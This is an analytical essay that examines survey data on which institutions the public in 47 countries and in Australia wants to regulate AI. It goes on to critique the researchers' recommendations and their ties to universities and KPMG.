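Respondents also said who they thought should regulate AI. The table shows their answers in the 47-country survey, alongside the share of Australians who chose the closest equivalent to each answer in 2020.

| AI should be regulated by | Agree (%) | Neutral (%) | Disagree (%) | Australia 2020: ticked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International laws and regulation | 76 | 15 | 9 | Not offered |
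| Industry, government and regulators together | 71 | 17 | 12 | 60 |
| Government and/or existing regulators | 69 | 17 | 14 | 66 (government), 59 (existing regulators) |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65 | 17 | 18 | 42 |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64 | 21 | 15 | Not offered |

Most people in all 47 countries support international law to regulate AI, with national figures ranging from 60% to 86%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this is because people recognise that many AI systems come from multinational companies based abroad, which a national government may struggle to control.

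Respondents could agree with every option. The five percentages add up to 345, so the average person endorsed about three and a half of the five regulators. Some of these regulators are alternatives in practice. For instance, at least 29% of people must have agreed with both regulation by industry and regulation by an independent body, since 65% and 64% add up to 129%. So the figures show which arrangements people find acceptable, but not which one they would choose.

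The order at the bottom is also unclear. Industry is one point ahead of an independent regulator on agreement, but more people oppose industry, so subtracting disagreement from agreement gives 47 for industry and 49 for the regulator. The independent regulator is last mainly because more people are neutral about it, and few countries had such a body for them to judge.

Some people also endorsed a regulator without agreeing that AI needs regulation. Overall, 70% said AI needs regulation, while 76% wanted international law. In India, 48% said AI needs regulation, while at least 60% supported international law. People who endorsed a regulator but not regulation may have taken the question to mean "if anyone regulates AI, it should be...", or they may tend to agree with any statement in a survey. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the four countries where a majority thinks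 there is already too much AI regulation.

### Wanting regulation from a government one doubts

These results seem to conflict, because people want government to regulate AI but have less confidence in it than in most other institutions. Lockey and colleagues noticed this in 2020, when 66% of Australians selected government as a regulator but only 32% had high confidence in the federal government to govern AI. At least 34% therefore wanted government regulation without having high confidence in the federal government to govern AI.

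The conflict is weaker than it looks, though. In Australia, 68% of people had at least moderate confidence in the federal government to govern AI, and 66% chose it as a regulator, so it is possible that nobody chose it despite having low confidence in it. How many people did can't be determined from the published totals, because that would require matching each person's two answers.

Across the 47 countries, 69% of people want AI regulated by government or existing regulators and 40% have low confidence in government to develop and use AI, so at least 9% must hold both views. These views aren't necessarily inconsistent, since people may doubt that government can build AI and still think it can police companies. Some may also have had existing regulators in mind rather than government. The combination is probably more common in South Africa and the USA, where about half of people had low confidence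 in government over AI in late 2022.

Even people who expect government to regulate AI badly may see no better candidate, because governments can pass binding laws, fine companies and order products off the market, and universities and companies can't.

Australians probably picked government to regulate AI mainly because it was one of the most trusted options on the list. In 2020, more Australians had high confidence in the federal government to govern AI than in any other single body they could choose, including existing regulators (29%), technology companies (25%) and commercial organisations (19%).

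None of the surveys offered universities or defence forces as regulators. Their high scores for governing AI mean that people think they would act in the public interest if they governed it, but the data do not show that the public wants either of them to do so. Many people who trust a university to govern AI might be thinking of expert advice or safety research rather than enforcing rules on technology companies.

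### Australian surveys from 2026

A survey that allowed only one answer produced a very different ranking. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,010 adults that the research firm Talbot Mills ran in January. Asked who should be most responsible for managing the risks of AI, 38% chose government, 27% technology companies and AI providers, 12% the public and users, and 9% international bodies.

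International regulation came first in the 47-country survey, where people could approve of every option, but international bodies came last here. The questions differ, and this result comes from only one country, but the contrast suggests that support for international rules is widespread but not very strong. People may want a treaty and still expect their own government to do most of the regulating. The result also fits the 2020 figures, in which Australians had less confidence in international organisations to govern AI than in their federal government.

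The 27% who chose technology companies probably don't all trust them. Holding a company responsible for a risk can simply mean making it pay for the damage. In the same survey, 62% thought these companies were more likely to be pursuing profits at any cost than putting proper guardrails in place.

Safe AI Campaign also asked how strict the rules should be. Given three options, 53% of people chose a "balanced approach", 36% chose strict rules "even if it slows innovation", and 5% chose minimal rules. The interviewers then asked the balanced group which way they leaned. Including those leanings, 69% favored strict rules and 22% favored minimal rules. About 33 of the 69 points therefore came from people who had first chosen the balanced approach.

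Both results depend on the wording. The balanced option offered protection and innovation without mentioning any downside, so it was easy to like, while the minimal option described government as acting only after problems arose. Still, support for strict rules rose on both versions of the question after August 2025, from 28% to 36% with three options and from 64% to 69% with two. The wording didn't change, so it can't explain the increase. Safe AI Campaign favours enforceable rules for AI, so it has an interest in these results, although it published the 53% alongside the 69%.

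The Tech Policy Design Institute, an independent think tank in Canberra, surveyed more than 2,300 Australians and ran focus groups. It didn't make people choose between strict and light rules. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* that 85% supported government oversight and 49% preferred rules for particular sectors, either alone or combined with a general AI law. Support for regulation was 39% higher among people who broadly understood AI than among those who knew little about it, so the support probably doesn't come mainly from ignorance of the technology.

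### What the researchers recommend

The researchers have consistently advised governments to strengthen AI regulation. In 2020, Lockey and colleagues concluded that Australians expect government and existing regulators to take the lead, rather than leaving regulation to industry alone. In 2025, Gillespie and colleagues advised policymakers to look for gaps in current law, speed up enforceable national and international regulation, and work with "trusted technical experts" to make it effective. They also want industry to share the work through co-regulation.

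Gillespie and colleagues recommend that governments coordinate on international rules, and they point to standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Such standards are easier to agree on than treaties, but they are usually voluntary, whereas respondents had endorsed international "law and regulation". Binding rules look difficult to achieve. Gillespie and colleagues note that 58 countries signed an agreement at the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025, but the USA and the UK did not.

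The evidence of support for independent oversight is less clear. In iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*, KPMG partner James Mabbott says Australians expect an independent AI regulator, and the article presents this as a main message of the 17-country report. Most people accept the idea, but in the 47-country survey, people in most countries preferred national government regulation or co-regulation to an independent regulator. The best evidence of support for independent oversight comes from Australia in 2020, when independent, government-funded bodies came slightly ahead of the federal government.

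The researchers also argue that better regulation will raise trust in AI, because people who think the law is adequate trust AI more. For this to happen, people have to know about the regulation. In the 47-country survey, 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, and in January 2026 only 9% of Australians had heard of their government's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan. Gillespie and colleagues therefore tell governments to publicise the law as well as improve it.

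The European Union's adoption of its AI Act, a comprehensive law on AI, did not quickly raise Germans' confidence in regulation. The Act was adopted between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, and the share of Germans who considered AI regulation adequate fell from 41% to 31%, the largest drop in the 17 countries surveyed both times. Most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, and Germans had also become more worried about AI, so the law may still improve opinion later.

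### The case for partnership with universities

In 2020, Lockey and colleagues suggested that business and government partner with universities, research organisations and defence organisations on AI. In 2025, Gillespie and colleagues again suggested partnering with universities and research institutions, this time specifically to develop AI, but did not propose that universities become regulators.

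The surveys provide good evidence that people have more confidence in universities than in companies or government. But most people's experience of AI seems to come from companies, so low confidence in companies affects the AI that people actually use. More university research alone probably wouldn't fix that.

The next premise is that some of the public's confidence in a university will transfer to a company or ministry that works with it. The researchers did not test this, but the closest evidence is the "AI partnership" that Australians rated in 2020, presumably a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations. 27% of people had high confidence in it to govern AI, much closer to the 25% for technology companies than the 45% for universities. It did somewhat better on the share with at least moderate confidence, which was 65% for the partnership, 55% for technology companies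 and 82% for universities. This suggests that academic partners help a little, mainly by turning low confidence into moderate confidence. The evidence is thin, though, because the published label doesn't name the partners and 7% of people gave no rating.

If people trust universities because they don't sell AI, a university that helps a company sell it may lose some of that trust. Working with government might carry a similar risk. In 2020, 67% of Australians thought government innovates with AI for financial reasons, such as cutting labour costs, while 44% thought it does so for society's benefit. An experiment could test this by varying who built an AI system and including one built jointly by a company and a university.

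Even if trust transfers, the partnership may not deserve it. A company could put a university's name on a product without letting the academics change anything. People would then trust the product more without being any safer, which conflicts with the researchers' view that trust should match what a system can do. The advice to partner is much stronger if the academics can test the system, publish what they find and delay its release, because the case then rests on what they contribute. That contribution has to be judged from the results of actual partnerships, not from opinion surveys.

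Public trust in an institution is a reason to let it govern AI only if the institution is also competent to regulate, and trust is poor evidence of competence. Regulators need legal powers, inspectors, and procedures for hearing complaints and appeals, and most respondents have no reason to know whether a university could provide them. Many university laboratories also depend on technology companies for money or computing power, so they would have conflicts of interest. There is a stronger case for universities to advise regulators and test AI systems for them, which is close to what Gillespie and colleagues mean by working with technical experts.

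### The interests of the researchers and KPMG

University researchers found that the public trusts universities most, and then advised governments and companies to work with universities. Universities lead by a wide margin in most comparisons, so the researchers' interest in the result is a better reason to be careful about the advice than to doubt the finding. The advice goes further than the data and would benefit their employers.

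Accounting and consulting firms such as KPMG could earn money by helping companies comply with AI rules or by certifying their AI systems. Gillespie and colleagues recommend "independent third-party AI assurance" as one way for organisations to earn trust, but it was the least persuasive of the eight safeguards in their survey. 74% of people said it would make them more willing to trust an AI system, compared with 82% to 86% for the others, which include human oversight and the right to withhold one's data. Publishing this figure counts in the researchers' favour, since someone writing a report to sell assurance would probably have left it out.

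The researchers reply that they conducted and reported the 2025 study independently of the advisory board. The university and KPMG have not always been so clearly separate. In 2020 Gillespie's title was KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust, and Ali Akbari, who led KPMG Australia's work on AI capability and advised on that year's survey, later became a co-author of the 17-country report. Independence from the board also doesn't remove the researchers' own interest in seeing more work go to universities.
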